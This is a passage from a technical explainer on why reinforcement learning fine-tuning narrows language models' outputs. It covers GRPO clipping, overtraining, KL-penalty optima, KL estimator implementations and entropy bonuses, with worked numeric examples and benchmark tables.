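The effect of an update depends most on whether the advantage is positive or negative. A positive advantage raises the probability of the sampled token and lowers the probability of all the others. Since likely tokens are sampled most, these updates mainly make likely tokens likelier. Negative advantages take probability mostly from common tokens and spread it over the rest. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) likewise finds that correct samples sharpen existing reasoning patterns while incorrect ones promote exploration. Training on both kinds of tokens gave the best average accuracy on five math benchmarks, about 45%, compared with between 42% and 43% for either kind alone.

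Clipping also affects entropy. GRPO computes the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when it was sampled. With the standard setting, it stops pushing up a token with a positive advantage once this ratio exceeds 1.2, and stops pushing down a token with a negative advantage once the ratio falls below 0.8. A token sampled at probability 0.01 reaches the upper limit at 0.012, but one sampled at 0.9 can never reach it, because 1.2 times 0.9 is more than 1. The upper limit therefore lowers entropy by restraining unlikely tokens with positive advantages, while the lower limit raises entropy by protecting mostly unlikely tokens with negative advantages.

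Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, isolated this effect by training with random rewards, which give the model nothing to learn. With such rewards, unclipped updates leave entropy unchanged on average, to first order, but entropy fell in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models trained with the standard clipping limits. Their proof uses simplified updates and assumes that one token holds nearly all the probability at each position. In one Qwen model, a single token had a probability of at least 0.9 at 78% of positions before training and at 92% after 360 steps. When they started from random weights instead, where the policy is nearly uniform, entropy stayed roughly constant.

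Park and colleagues also tested the mechanism with a real optimizer and real rewards. They copied a training run after its first update and changed only the clipping in the second update. The upper limit lowered entropy by about 0.0015, and the lower limit raised it by about 0.0006. But clipping is only part of the cause, because with true rewards entropy still fell when they turned the upper limit off. Removing that limit from a 7-billion-parameter model's training raised average pass@32 on four math benchmarks from 53.5% to 58.5% over three runs, while average accuracy per answer barely changed.

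GRPO samples a large batch and then often updates the model several times on parts of it. The number of updates matters because those after the first use off-policy samples, which come from an older version of the model. In Jin and colleagues' runs, going from one update to four lowered the final entropy from 0.118 to 0.018. Average accuracy on the math benchmarks rose by less than one point, and pass@64 fell from 74.4% to 71.3%. More updates seem to amplify whatever change in entropy the other settings produce, since they made entropy rise faster when the higher upper threshold was already raising it.

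To study the effect of training data diversity, Jin and colleagues compared subsets of equal size, one chosen at random and the other by clustering similar problems. The clustered subsets led to lower entropy at every size except about 5,000 problems. Entropy also fell as the subsets got smaller, but this result is harder to interpret because the amount of data changed along with its variety. Yet a model trained on only 616 clustered problems performed about as well as one trained on all 17,000.

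### Training past the point of benefit

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, ask which updates do the damage. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, its chance of solving it at least once in k tries is $1-(1-p)^k$. Suppose one of eight training attempts succeeds, and take 1/8 as the true probability. The chance of at least one success in 256 tries is then already

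$$1-(7/8)^{256}\approx 1-10^{-15}.$$

Further training on this problem can make its solution more reliable and concentrate probability on the solutions the model already samples most, but it can't noticeably raise pass@256. Chen and colleagues call this overtraining, relative to the chosen measure. The argument is a little too strong, because a problem with a true success rate of 1% has about an 8% chance of being solved at least once in eight attempts but only a 92% chance in 256, so training could still raise its pass@256.

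In one experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained for 20 epochs on the MATH dataset with no KL penalty. The share of problems the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16% to 64%, so most of the later training went to problems it could already solve. On the average of two harder benchmarks, MinervaMath and OlympiadBench, pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between epochs 5 and 20, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

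Chen and colleagues found that training made some problems solvable that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but that the model lost the ability to solve a larger number. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, report a similar pattern for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, counting a problem as solved if any of 256 attempts was correct. After 30 training steps, the model could solve 13 new OlympiadBench problems but could no longer solve 22 others. After 300 steps, it had gained 5 and lost 61.

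In the most direct test, Chen and colleagues trained the model only on problems with a particular number of successes in eight attempts. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks when they used only problems with no successes, and tended to fall when they used only problems with more successes. This fits the overtraining account, but the effect of positive and negative advantages could also explain it. Rewards were +1 and −1, so problems with no successes produced only negative updates, and fully solved problems produced only positive ones. To tell which matters more, an experiment would have to vary problem difficulty and the sign of the updates separately.

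Stopping training early is a simple remedy that follows from this account. With a version of the algorithm that gives less weight to successes, stopping after 5 epochs instead of 20 raised pass@256 on MinervaMath from 77.9% to 79.4%, close to the base model's 80.9%. But pass@1 fell from 38.9% to 36.0%, so the extra epochs still helped somewhat for users who want only one answer.

### Token entropy and the variety of answers

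Within one training setup, entropy collapse is often a sign of mode collapse. Jin and colleagues found that response diversity closely tracked entropy during training. Across 15 clipping settings for one model, Park and colleagues found that entropy was strongly associated with pass@32 but not clearly associated with average accuracy.

Token entropy and the variety of a model's answers don't always change together. Suppose a model always writes the same hundred-token reply except for one token, where it chooses between "book" and "scarf" with equal probability. Its average token entropy is only 0.007 nats, yet it recommends each item half the time. If its wording had once been more varied, its entropy would have fallen without any loss of variety in its recommendations.

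Real examples are less clear-cut. In Jin and colleagues' run with one update per batch, token entropy fell from about 0.37 to 0.12 while average pass@64 on the math benchmarks rose from 68% to 74%. The model found correct answers to more problems, although higher accuracy may have hidden some loss of variety. Wu and colleagues measured the entropy of the final answers in 32 responses per question. They compared two reasoning models trained from the same checkpoint, Skywork-OR1-7B, with a token entropy of 0.16, and AceReason-7B, with 0.23. Skywork's answer entropy was nevertheless slightly higher, at 0.54 compared with 0.50, and it was higher on all five benchmarks. But this compares two trained models, and both had lower answer entropy than the checkpoint they started from.

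There is stronger evidence for the reverse case, in which token entropy rises while answer entropy falls. ProRL, a long reinforcement learning run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, raised average token entropy from 0.44 to 0.52, while answer entropy fell from 1.30 to 0.66. In a 32-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO with a higher upper clipping threshold, token entropy rose from 0.18 to 0.29 and answer entropy fell from 1.61 to 0.61. Both models became much more accurate, so part of the fall in answer entropy came from losing wrong answers. But *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) finds that answer entropy also falls on questions the base model almost never solved, where training often concentrated the answers on a wrong one.

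An average over tokens can also hide which tokens are uncertain. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) reports that DAPO training of a Qwen model mainly changed the entropy of tokens that were already uncertain, and tended to raise it, while the entropy of other tokens stayed nearly constant. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) points out that a model can keep its token entropy high by choosing randomly among plausible words that all lead to invalid reasoning.

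## The KL penalty: what it preserves and what it lets collapse

A KL penalty determines how a policy should divide its probability among answers with equal reward, which expected reward alone does not. For any penalty weight β above zero, exactly one policy is best, and it has a simple formula.

### The best policy

For a single prompt, the objective with a KL penalty is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

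Since r(y) equals β times the logarithm of $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

The denominator doesn't sum to 1, but dividing it by its sum Z turns it into a probability distribution, π*:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*).$$

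Z doesn't depend on the policy, and the remaining KL divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. π* multiplies each output's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward.

Suppose the reference policy recommends a book 60% of the time and a scarf 20% of the time, and leaves the answer blank the other 20%. Either gift earns a reward of 1, and a blank earns 0. The best policies are as follows.

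| β | A book | A scarf | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 68.7% | 22.9% | 8.4% |
| 0.5 | 72.5% | 24.2% | 3.3% |
| 0.1 | 75.0% | 25.0% | 0.001% |

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* interprets the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, the exponentiated reward is the evidence, and π* is the posterior. Training with the penalty then amounts to variational inference, which fits a model to a posterior that is hard to sample from directly. The paper argues that the penalty preserves the original model's fluency and variety because it trains the model to match a whole distribution.

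This reading distinguishes a wrong target distribution from training that fails to reach the target. The paper acknowledges that the reading doesn't explain why expected reward in RLHF experiments rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, and that it gives little guidance on choosing β. The posterior can also be very narrow when β is small, because a small β strengthens the evidence, and strong enough evidence overwhelms almost any prior.

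### Small preferences become near-certainties

Z cancels when we compare two outputs, which leaves

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}+\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

Suppose labelers prefer the book to the scarf 80% of the time. An accurate reward model then scores the book higher by ln 4, or 1.386. If the reference policy gives both answers the same probability, the best policy favors the book by $4^{1/\beta}$ to 1. At β = 0.1 that is about a million to one, so the policy recommends the book 99.9999% of the time. The table also includes a nearly even preference.

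| β | Majority answer, 51/49 preference | Majority answer, 80/20 preference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 59.9% | 99.9999% |
| 0.01 | 98.2% | almost exactly 100% |
| No penalty | 100% | 100% |

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that both RLHF and DPO can amplify majority preferences by several orders of magnitude. It attributes this to the KL term, which both keeps the model near the reference and spreads probability. Its method weights these two effects separately.

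Whether the amplification does harm depends on why the labelers disagreed. If one in five misread a factual question, the policy should give the majority's answer every time, but if one in five prefers scarves, the policy has dropped a legitimate taste. A reward model fitted to pooled comparisons gives the same score difference in both cases. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) proposes a regularizer whose best policy reproduces the preference probabilities implied by the reward model, but only for prompts where the answer depends on opinion or taste.

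### Equal rewards keep the reference policy's proportions

In RLVR, correct answers usually all get the same reward. The last term of the ratio formula is then zero, and two correct answers keep the probability ratio they had in the reference policy. In the gift example, the book is three times as likely as the scarf at every β. Reducing β makes blank answers rarer but doesn't change the scarf's share of the good answers. The same is true of whole kinds of answers. If one approach to a proof is fifteen times as common as another in the reference policy, and both always succeed, the best policy keeps that ratio.

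This is a strong form of preservation as well as a limit. When rewards are 0 or 1 and β is close to zero, the best policy is the reference policy with its wrong answers removed, so all the variety among correct answers survives. The choice of β is also less delicate than Sinha and colleagues suggest when they write that a KL penalty merely opposes the pressure toward collapse and needs careful tuning. Their description fits unequal rewards, but when rewards are equal, even a tiny β has the same balanced optimum. However, a tiny β pulls the policy toward that optimum only weakly, and noise can overwhelm the pull.

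Because the best policy keeps the reference policy's proportions, the penalty can't undo earlier losses such as those in Olmo 3.

### Is collapse built into the objective?

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues from these ratios that a collapsed policy is often the correct solution to the problem developers pose. In those cases, better optimization or exploration would not help. With β at 0.001, a common setting according to the paper, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better of two otherwise equal outputs more than 10⁴³ times as likely.

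They also consider outputs that differ in both reward and reference probability. In one simulation, a common answer had a reward of 0.75 and a rarer one had a reward of 1, and the common answer was about 6.7 times as likely under the reference. The two are equally likely in the best policy only if

$$\beta=\frac{1-0.75}{\ln 6.7}\approx 0.13.$$

At β = 0.15, the common answer is still more likely than the better one, by about 1.3 to 1. At 0.10, the better answer is more likely by 1.8 to 1, and at 0.01 by around ten billion to one. So β mostly determines which answer is more likely, and both have substantial probability only in a narrow range of β.

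Other papers use the same formula to reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the best policy gives every output a nonzero probability, provided the reference does, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. Both papers have the mathematics right, but they define collapse differently. GX-Chen and colleagues call a policy diverse only if every high-reward output has a high probability, while the other paper requires only that no probability be zero. In the 80/20 example, the scarf keeps a probability of one in a million, which meets the second standard, but people asking for gift ideas would almost never see it.

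One of GX-Chen and colleagues' own experiments suggests that the objective isn't the only cause of collapse. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to output 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either. Across several seeds and values of β, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which the base model already favored. But under the formula, equal rewards should preserve the base model's proportions at any β. Runs that settled on 2 must therefore have missed the optimum, as did any run that eliminated a number the base model produced regularly. A better explanation for these runs than the target distribution is that policy-gradient training reinforces chance differences in what the model samples.

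### Changing the reward to even out the target

If the objective has the wrong target, developers can choose a better one. GX-Chen and colleagues do this with mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA). In each batch, the method takes the outputs whose reward reaches a threshold and picks the one with the highest reference probability as an anchor, z. It leaves poor outputs alone and gives every good output the reward

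$$\bar r(y)=r(z)+\beta\left(\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\right).$$

A good output gets a larger bonus the less likely it is under the reference. Substituting this reward into the formula for π* cancels the output's reference probability, so all good outputs become equally likely. In the gift example with β = 0.1, the book is the anchor and the scarf's reward rises from 1 to 1 + 0.1 ln 3, or 1.11. This small increase turns a 75/25 split into an even one.

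With MARA, many runs on the random-number task learned to produce 1 and 2 about equally often. The results on realistic tasks are more modest. On creative questions, Qwen3-1.7B gave an average of 3.96 functionally different answers after training with GRPO, 4.14 with MARA and the usual KL penalty, and 4.62 with MARA and the KL penalty taken in the opposite order, each with a standard error of about 0.25. Scores from a separate reward model also rose, from 1.32 to 1.45 and 1.60, but embedding diversity didn't improve. In two drug-design tasks, MARA found more unique high-scoring molecules on average but no consistent increase in structurally distinct groups.

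The equal shares apply to individual outputs, not to kinds of output. If there are 35 good ways to recommend a book and 7 to recommend a scarf, a policy that is uniform over all 42 recommends a book five times out of six. MARA also weakens the penalty where a flawed reward model is most dangerous. An unnatural text that the reward model wrongly scores highly would receive an extra bonus for being unlikely under the reference model. This is less of a problem when the reward comes from a reliable checker than when it comes from a learned model.

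Other remedies keep the KL penalty but change its effect or its reference policy. Under the inverse probability scaling of Sinha and colleagues, β only sets the balance between sampling in proportion to reward and following the reference policy. *SAGE*, a method presented at ICML, reshapes the reference policy to give more weight to underrepresented lines of reasoning where the model is uncertain. It keeps a reference policy because a model without one may exploit flaws in the reward.

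### When the penalty preserves variety

The clearest evidence that the KL penalty preserves diversity comes from a task simple enough that every solution can be counted. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer to write routes between points in a 100-node graph. They measured diversity as the number of different correct routes in 100 samples for the same start and destination.

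Without a KL penalty, the model reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs but then kept losing diversity until it produced only one route for each pair. Its accuracy on new pairs also declined as training continued. With a penalty, the model kept many routes but made more mistakes on the training pairs, and a higher penalty weight strengthened both effects.

Their analysis explains the trade-off. At a stable point of training, the probability of a step k along the route is either zero or proportional to

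$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(k)\,e^{p(k)/\beta},$$

where p(k) is the chance that a route taking that step turns out to be valid. The penalty keeps a valid but unusual step from disappearing, and also keeps it from becoming common. This helps if the reference model already finds good routes and hurts if it rarely does. The "either zero" also matters. The ideal policy gives every option some probability, but a policy that never samples an option gets no signal to bring it back, so training can come to rest without it.

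A one-layer model is very different from a commercial assistant, but these runs varied only the weight of the penalty, which isn't possible when comparing released models. The result also agrees with Dierking and colleagues' finding that stronger regularization toward the base model preserved more of that model's ability to express both sides of a question.

### The step penalty

A KL penalty can also compare the policy with the one from the previous update. This step penalty, with weight λ, limits how far a single update can go, much as clipping does in PPO. If each update reached its exact optimum, the earlier formula would give

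$$\pi_{t+1}\propto\pi_t\,e^{r/\lambda},\qquad\text{and so}\qquad \pi_T\propto\pi_0\,e^{Tr/\lambda}.$$

The reward's influence grows with the number of updates T. Ten updates with λ = 1 lead to the same policy as a fixed reference with β = 0.1, so the 80/20 preference again becomes a million to one. After ten more updates, it is a trillion to one. A step penalty alone therefore controls only how fast the policy concentrates, so the final concentration depends on when training stops.

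When developers penalize KL divergence from both a fixed reference model and the previous policy (the step penalty), only the fixed-reference penalty affects the final optimum. Once the policy stops changing, it equals its predecessor, so the step penalty is zero and the policy is proportional to π_ref times $e^{r/\beta}$. The step penalty can still improve the path to that optimum, for instance by averaging out errors in successive updates.

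The distinction is less clear when the reference is replaced during training. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, note that ProRL, the long reinforcement learning run in which token entropy rose while answer entropy fell, periodically resets its reference model. If the new reference is a recent copy of the policy, the penalty acts like a step penalty with very long steps. It discourages further losses after the reset but does not push the policy to recover what it lost before.

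### Reversing the order of the KL divergence

Many researchers blame collapse on the order of the usual penalty, KL(π||π_ref), which they call "mode-seeking". They recommend KL(π_ref||π), which most of them call forward KL, because it is "mass-covering". A small example shows where the labels come from. Suppose the reference recommends a book 80% of the time and a scarf 20% of the time. A policy that always recommends a book has a KL(π||π_ref) of ln(1/0.8), or 0.223, so the usual order penalizes dropping the scarf very little. In the opposite order, the penalty is 1.34 when the scarf's probability is one in ten thousand, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

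But the penalty is only part of the objective. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the best policy for expected reward minus β KL(π_ref||π):

$$\pi(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda-r(y)},$$

where the constant Λ is larger than the highest reward and makes the probabilities sum to 1. (The formula assumes that the reference gives some probability to a top-scoring output.) Two outputs with equal rewards again keep their reference ratio, so forward KL doesn't help a rare correct answer catch up with a common one either.

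The order makes a large difference when rewards are unequal. In the 80/20 example with an even reference and β = 0.1, the formula gives the scarf a probability of about 3.5%, compared with one in a million under the usual penalty. At β = 0.001, the formula gives it only about 0.04%. The probability shrinks roughly in proportion to β, much more slowly than the exponential decline under the usual penalty, but coverage still isn't guaranteed. Forward KL also preserves bad outputs. With β = 0.1 in the earlier three-answer example, the best policy leaves 1.8% of answers blank, compared with 0.001% under the usual penalty.

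GX-Chen and colleagues also object that the mass-covering intuition comes from a different problem, fitting a simple distribution to a complicated fixed one by minimizing forward KL. When forward KL is a penalty added to reward maximization, the gradient of the objective doesn't in general match that of a forward KL divergence to any fixed target.

The experiments are nevertheless fairly favorable to forward KL. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries in SQL. They also tested Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of the two distributions with their average. The table gives success rates in percent on Bird, the benchmark matching the training data; Spider, a different SQL benchmark; and six math benchmarks that allowed 8 to 64 attempts.

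| Training | Bird, one attempt | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Math average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| KL(π‖π_ref) | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| KL(π_ref‖π) | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

On Bird, forward and reverse KL preserved about the same multi-attempt success, and both did better than training without a penalty. So reverse KL, the usual penalty, preserved useful variety on the training task. Forward KL did better on other tasks, where reverse KL matched or did worse than training without a penalty.

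The comparison changes more than the order, though. In the forward-KL runs, Li and colleagues applied the divergence only to problems that the starting model solved in at least six of eight attempts, and trained on the rest with no penalty. They estimated the divergence from correct answers sampled in advance from the starting model. Minimizing forward KL on these samples is the same as supervised training on them, so the model kept training on answers the starting model had already gotten right. This may explain why skills outside the training task survived.

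A further test with Jensen–Shannon divergence broadened the protection by using all the training problems for both reward and rehearsal. Pass@16 on Bird rose to 76.6%, above the starting model, but success on a single attempt fell to 57.4%, below GRPO.

*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li et al., 2026) is motivated by forward KL but doesn't minimize it. Its method, DMPO, samples a group of answers and gives each a target share proportional to $e^{r/\alpha}$, where α is a temperature. It then computes the policy's shares from the average log probability per token and penalizes their squared difference from the targets. Equally rewarded answers in a group get equal targets, which neither kind of KL penalty provides. On hard combinatorial problems, solution quality relative to near-optimal solutions was 43.9%, compared with 40.1% for GRPO, and math accuracy rose by 2 points. These gains are consistent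 with more exploration, but the metrics measure quality rather than variety. The method also can't protect an answer that never appears in a group.

### When the code implements a different penalty

The common estimators of the KL divergence use the ratio $\delta=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)/\pi(y)$ for an output y sampled from the policy:

$$k_1=-\log\delta,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12(\log\delta)^2,\qquad k_3=\delta-1-\log\delta.$$

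The k1 and k3 estimators both average to KL(π||π_ref). Many developers prefer k3 because it is never negative and usually varies less between samples. But an estimator can be accurate and still have the wrong gradient.

The penalty's effect also depends on where the estimate is used. Code can subtract it from the reward as a plain number, as PPO implementations usually do, or add it to the loss and differentiate through it, as in GRPO. Either choice is equivalent to adjusting the reward of a sampled output. The table gives those adjustments, as multiples of β, for a policy that recommends a book 90% of the time and a scarf 10%, with a reference at 80% and 20%.

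| Estimator and place | A book | A scarf | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | −0.118 | +0.693 | Gradient of KL(π‖π_ref), as intended |
| k2 in the loss | −0.118 | +0.693 | The same |
| k1 in the loss | −1 | −1 | None |
| k3 in the loss | −0.111 | +1 | Gradient of KL(π_ref‖π) |
| k3 in the reward | −0.007 | −0.307 | Moves the policy further from the reference |

With k1 in the loss, every output gets the same adjustment, so the average effect is zero and only noise remains. With k3 in the reward, the scarf loses reward because its probability has changed, even though it is already too rare, so the update makes it even rarer.

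Putting k3 in the loss, as GRPO usually does, gives on average the gradient of the KL divergence taken in the opposite order. For full responses, this applies token by token along text sampled from the policy. Liu and colleagues point out that the resulting correction is asymmetric. If an output is 100 times as likely under the policy as under the reference, the correct adjustment is −4.6β, but k3 in the loss gives only −0.99β. If the output is 100 times less likely, k3 gives +99β instead of +4.6β. The penalty is therefore weak when the policy concentrates probability on outputs that are unlikely under the reference, and occasionally very strong when a sample contains an output that the policy has almost stopped producing.

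Training results mostly agree with the algebra. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with k1 in the loss and found the run almost indistinguishable from one with no penalty. With k2 in the loss, the policy stayed closer to the reference than with k3 and had slightly higher entropy. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics with four of the five combinations, leaving out k2. With k3 in the reward, performance collapsed partially or completely at every β, and k1 in the loss made many runs unstable. Training was stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, but k1 in the reward gave higher accuracy. At β = 0.05, its relative advantage for Qwen averaged 6% on math tests and 19% on science questions outside the training domain.

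Shah and colleagues measured accuracy, so their results don't show which version keeps answers more varied. Those runs used samples from the current policy. When samples come from an older policy, none of the four combinations gives the exact gradient for whole responses. The two stable versions still prevented instabilities that occurred without a penalty in runs with long delays between sampling and updating. A KL penalty can therefore improve a score by stabilizing training, regardless of its effect on diversity.

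These differences make papers harder to compare. A GRPO run described as using reverse KL may follow a forward-KL gradient, and two runs "with KL" at the same β may have different regularizers. If the code puts k1 in the loss, an ablation that removes the KL penalty only removes gradient noise.

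## The entropy bonus and its overlap with the KL penalty

A KL penalty already contains an entropy bonus, as Ziegler and colleagues noticed, along with a term that draws the policy toward the reference. Adding a separate entropy bonus increases the weight on entropy relative to that term.

### The entropy inside the penalty

Splitting the logarithm in the definition of KL divergence gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\underbrace{-\sum_y\pi(y)\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}_{\text{cross-entropy}}\;-\;\underbrace{\Big(-\sum_y\pi(y)\log\pi(y)\Big)}_{\text{entropy }H(\pi)}.$$

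The cross-entropy is high when the policy produces outputs that are unlikely under the reference. In the example that introduced KL divergence, where the policy recommends a book 90% of the time and the reference 80%, the cross-entropy is 0.362 and the entropy is 0.325. Their difference is the KL divergence of 0.037 computed there.

Minimizing cross-entropy alone would produce a policy that always writes the reference's single most likely output, while maximizing entropy alone would produce one that writes every possible output equally often. When the two terms have equal weights and there is no reward, the optimal policy is the reference policy.

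Adding a separate entropy bonus with weight α breaks this equality:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}[r(y)]+\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)]+(\alpha+\beta)\,H(\pi).$$

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Policy Gradient*, interpret the middle term as a reward. If the reference were the best policy for some earlier reward plus an entropy bonus, log π_ref would equal that earlier reward up to scale and a constant. Training with the KL penalty would then optimize the new policy for both the old and new rewards. Language models aren't pretrained that way, but log π_ref can still serve as a score for how plausible a text is.

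### The best policy with both terms

The rearrangement that gave the best policy for the KL penalty alone works here too. The objective equals (α+β) log Z minus (α+β) KL(π||π*), where

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}\,e^{r(y)/(\alpha+\beta)}.$$

If the reference is uniform, raising it to a power gives the same value for every output, and this factor cancels in normalization. The best policy then depends on the weights only through their sum, so a KL penalty alone with weight α+β gives the same best policy as both terms together.

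For any other reference, the exponent β/(α+β) flattens the reference probabilities. Take two outputs with equal rewards, one 25 times as likely as the other under the reference. A KL penalty preserves that ratio at every β, but with α = β the exponent is ½ and the ratio falls to 5. (A single β can sometimes imitate both terms by accident, if the reward happens to be a linear function of log π_ref. With only two possible outputs and unequal rewards, it always is.)

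The amount of flattening depends on the ratio of α to β, not on α alone. With β = 0.05, a bonus of α = 0.001 lowers the 25-to-1 ratio only to about 23 to 1. With β = 0.001, the same bonus lowers it to 5 to 1.

The gift example shows the effect with four answers. A book, a scarf and a concert ticket each earn a reward of 1, and a blank answer earns 0. All other figures are percentages.

| Weights | Book | Scarf | Ticket | Blank |
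|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 50 | 30 | 2 | 18 |
| β = 0.5 | 59.2 | 35.5 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| β = 1 | 56.4 | 33.9 | 2.3 | 7.5 |
| α = β = 0.5 | 45.6 | 35.3 | 9.1 | 10.1 |
| α = β = 0.1 | 50.5 | 39.1 | 10.1 | 0.2 |

Adding a bonus of 0.5 to a KL penalty of 0.5 raises the ticket from 2.4% to 9.1%, which no value of β could do. It also raises the blank from 2.9% to 10.1%, mostly because the reward counts for less, not because of flattening. Doubling β instead, which gives entropy the same total weight, brings the blank to 7.5%. Reducing both weights to 0.1 keeps the flattening and almost eliminates the blank.

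Another way to write the objective makes the flattening easier to see. It is the same as a KL penalty with weight α+β and the reward

$$r(y)-\alpha\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y),$$

which pays extra for outputs that the reference rarely produces. MARA, the method of GX-Chen and colleagues, pays a similar premium, but only to outputs whose reward reaches a threshold. An entropy bonus pays it to good and bad outputs alike. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, study the mirror image, where the reward is log π_ref itself. The best policy under a KL penalty is then the reference raised to the power 1+1/β, which makes likely outputs even likelier.

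The extra probability that an entropy bonus gives to bad outputs is a serious problem in language, since there are far more ways to write nonsense than sense. Suppose one good answer has a reference probability of 99%, and a million nonsense texts share the remaining 1% equally. The reward is 1 for the good answer and 0 for nonsense. With a KL coefficient of β = 1 and no entropy bonus, the best policy gives the good answer 99.6% of the time. With β = 0.5 and an entropy coefficient of α = 0.5, it writes nonsense 97% of the time, because taking square roots of the reference probabilities multiplies the nonsense texts' combined weight by 10,000. Reducing α to 0.05, a tenth of β, keeps nonsense below 1%.

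### Soft Preference Learning

*On the optimum alone*, then, a modest bonus could recover rare good answers that a KL penalty leaves rare. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* tests this with a method called Soft Preference Learning, which gives entropy and cross-entropy separate weights. The paper uses α for the total weight on entropy, which is α+β here. Its training loss is a small change to DPO. For a preferred answer y and a rejected answer y′, training maximizes

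$$\log\sigma\left((\alpha+\beta)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi(y')}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')}\right),$$

where σ is the logistic function. Setting α to zero gives ordinary DPO.

The best policy under this loss is the best DPO policy for the same β with every output's probability raised to the power 1/τ and rescaled, where

$$\tau=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

The paper calls τ a global temperature, meaning that it acts on the probabilities of whole outputs. Temperature usually refers to a setting that flattens or sharpens the distribution of each next token during generation. Values above 1 make unlikely tokens more common.

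In theory, a large enough bonus makes the policy reflect how people are divided. When α+β = 1 and the reference model gives both responses equal probability, an 80/20 preference produces an 80/20 policy, whereas DPO's optimum at β = 0.1 is a million-to-one split. In practice, the researchers got their best results with much smaller bonuses, and they suggest that noisy labels are one reason. Raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in one of the datasets, and if much of that disagreement is error, favoring the majority removes some of the error.

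For chat, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with β = 0.1 and entropy bonuses (α) from 0 to 1, then sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. They compared three measures of quality with three of diversity, and Soft Preference Learning offered a better trade-off than DPO with a raised token temperature in all nine comparisons. In six of the nine, it beat every sampling method they tried, including methods that discard unlikely tokens. When they asked for short stories about a doctor, the DPO model kept reusing the same name. Raising the token temperature to 1.4 produced more variety but also strings of non-words, while a bonus of α = 0.1 produced similar variety with far fewer errors. Quality still fell as the bonus grew.

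To test repeated sampling, they trained another Mistral model on a broad preference dataset and gave it 128 attempts at each math problem. GSM8K problems counted as hard if an existing Mistral model needed more than 64 attempts to solve them. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, with β = 0.1 throughout.

| Method | Hard GSM8K, one attempt | Hard GSM8K, 128 attempts | Medium GSM8K, 128 | Hard MATH, 128 | Medium MATH, 128 |
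|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.4 | 48.8 | 85.3 | 28.0 | 69.1 |
| DPO, token temperature 1.1 | 1.2 | 54.1 | 80.2 | 30.6 | 62.7 |
| DPO, token temperature 1.2 | 0.6 | 21.7 | 63.9 | 21.3 | 46.9 |
| Bonus α = 0.01 (τ = 1.1) | 1.2 | 58.3 | 81.1 | 29.2 | 62.0 |
| Bonus α = 0.02 (τ = 1.2) | 0.9 | 43.1 | 74.4 | 31.9 | 67.0 |

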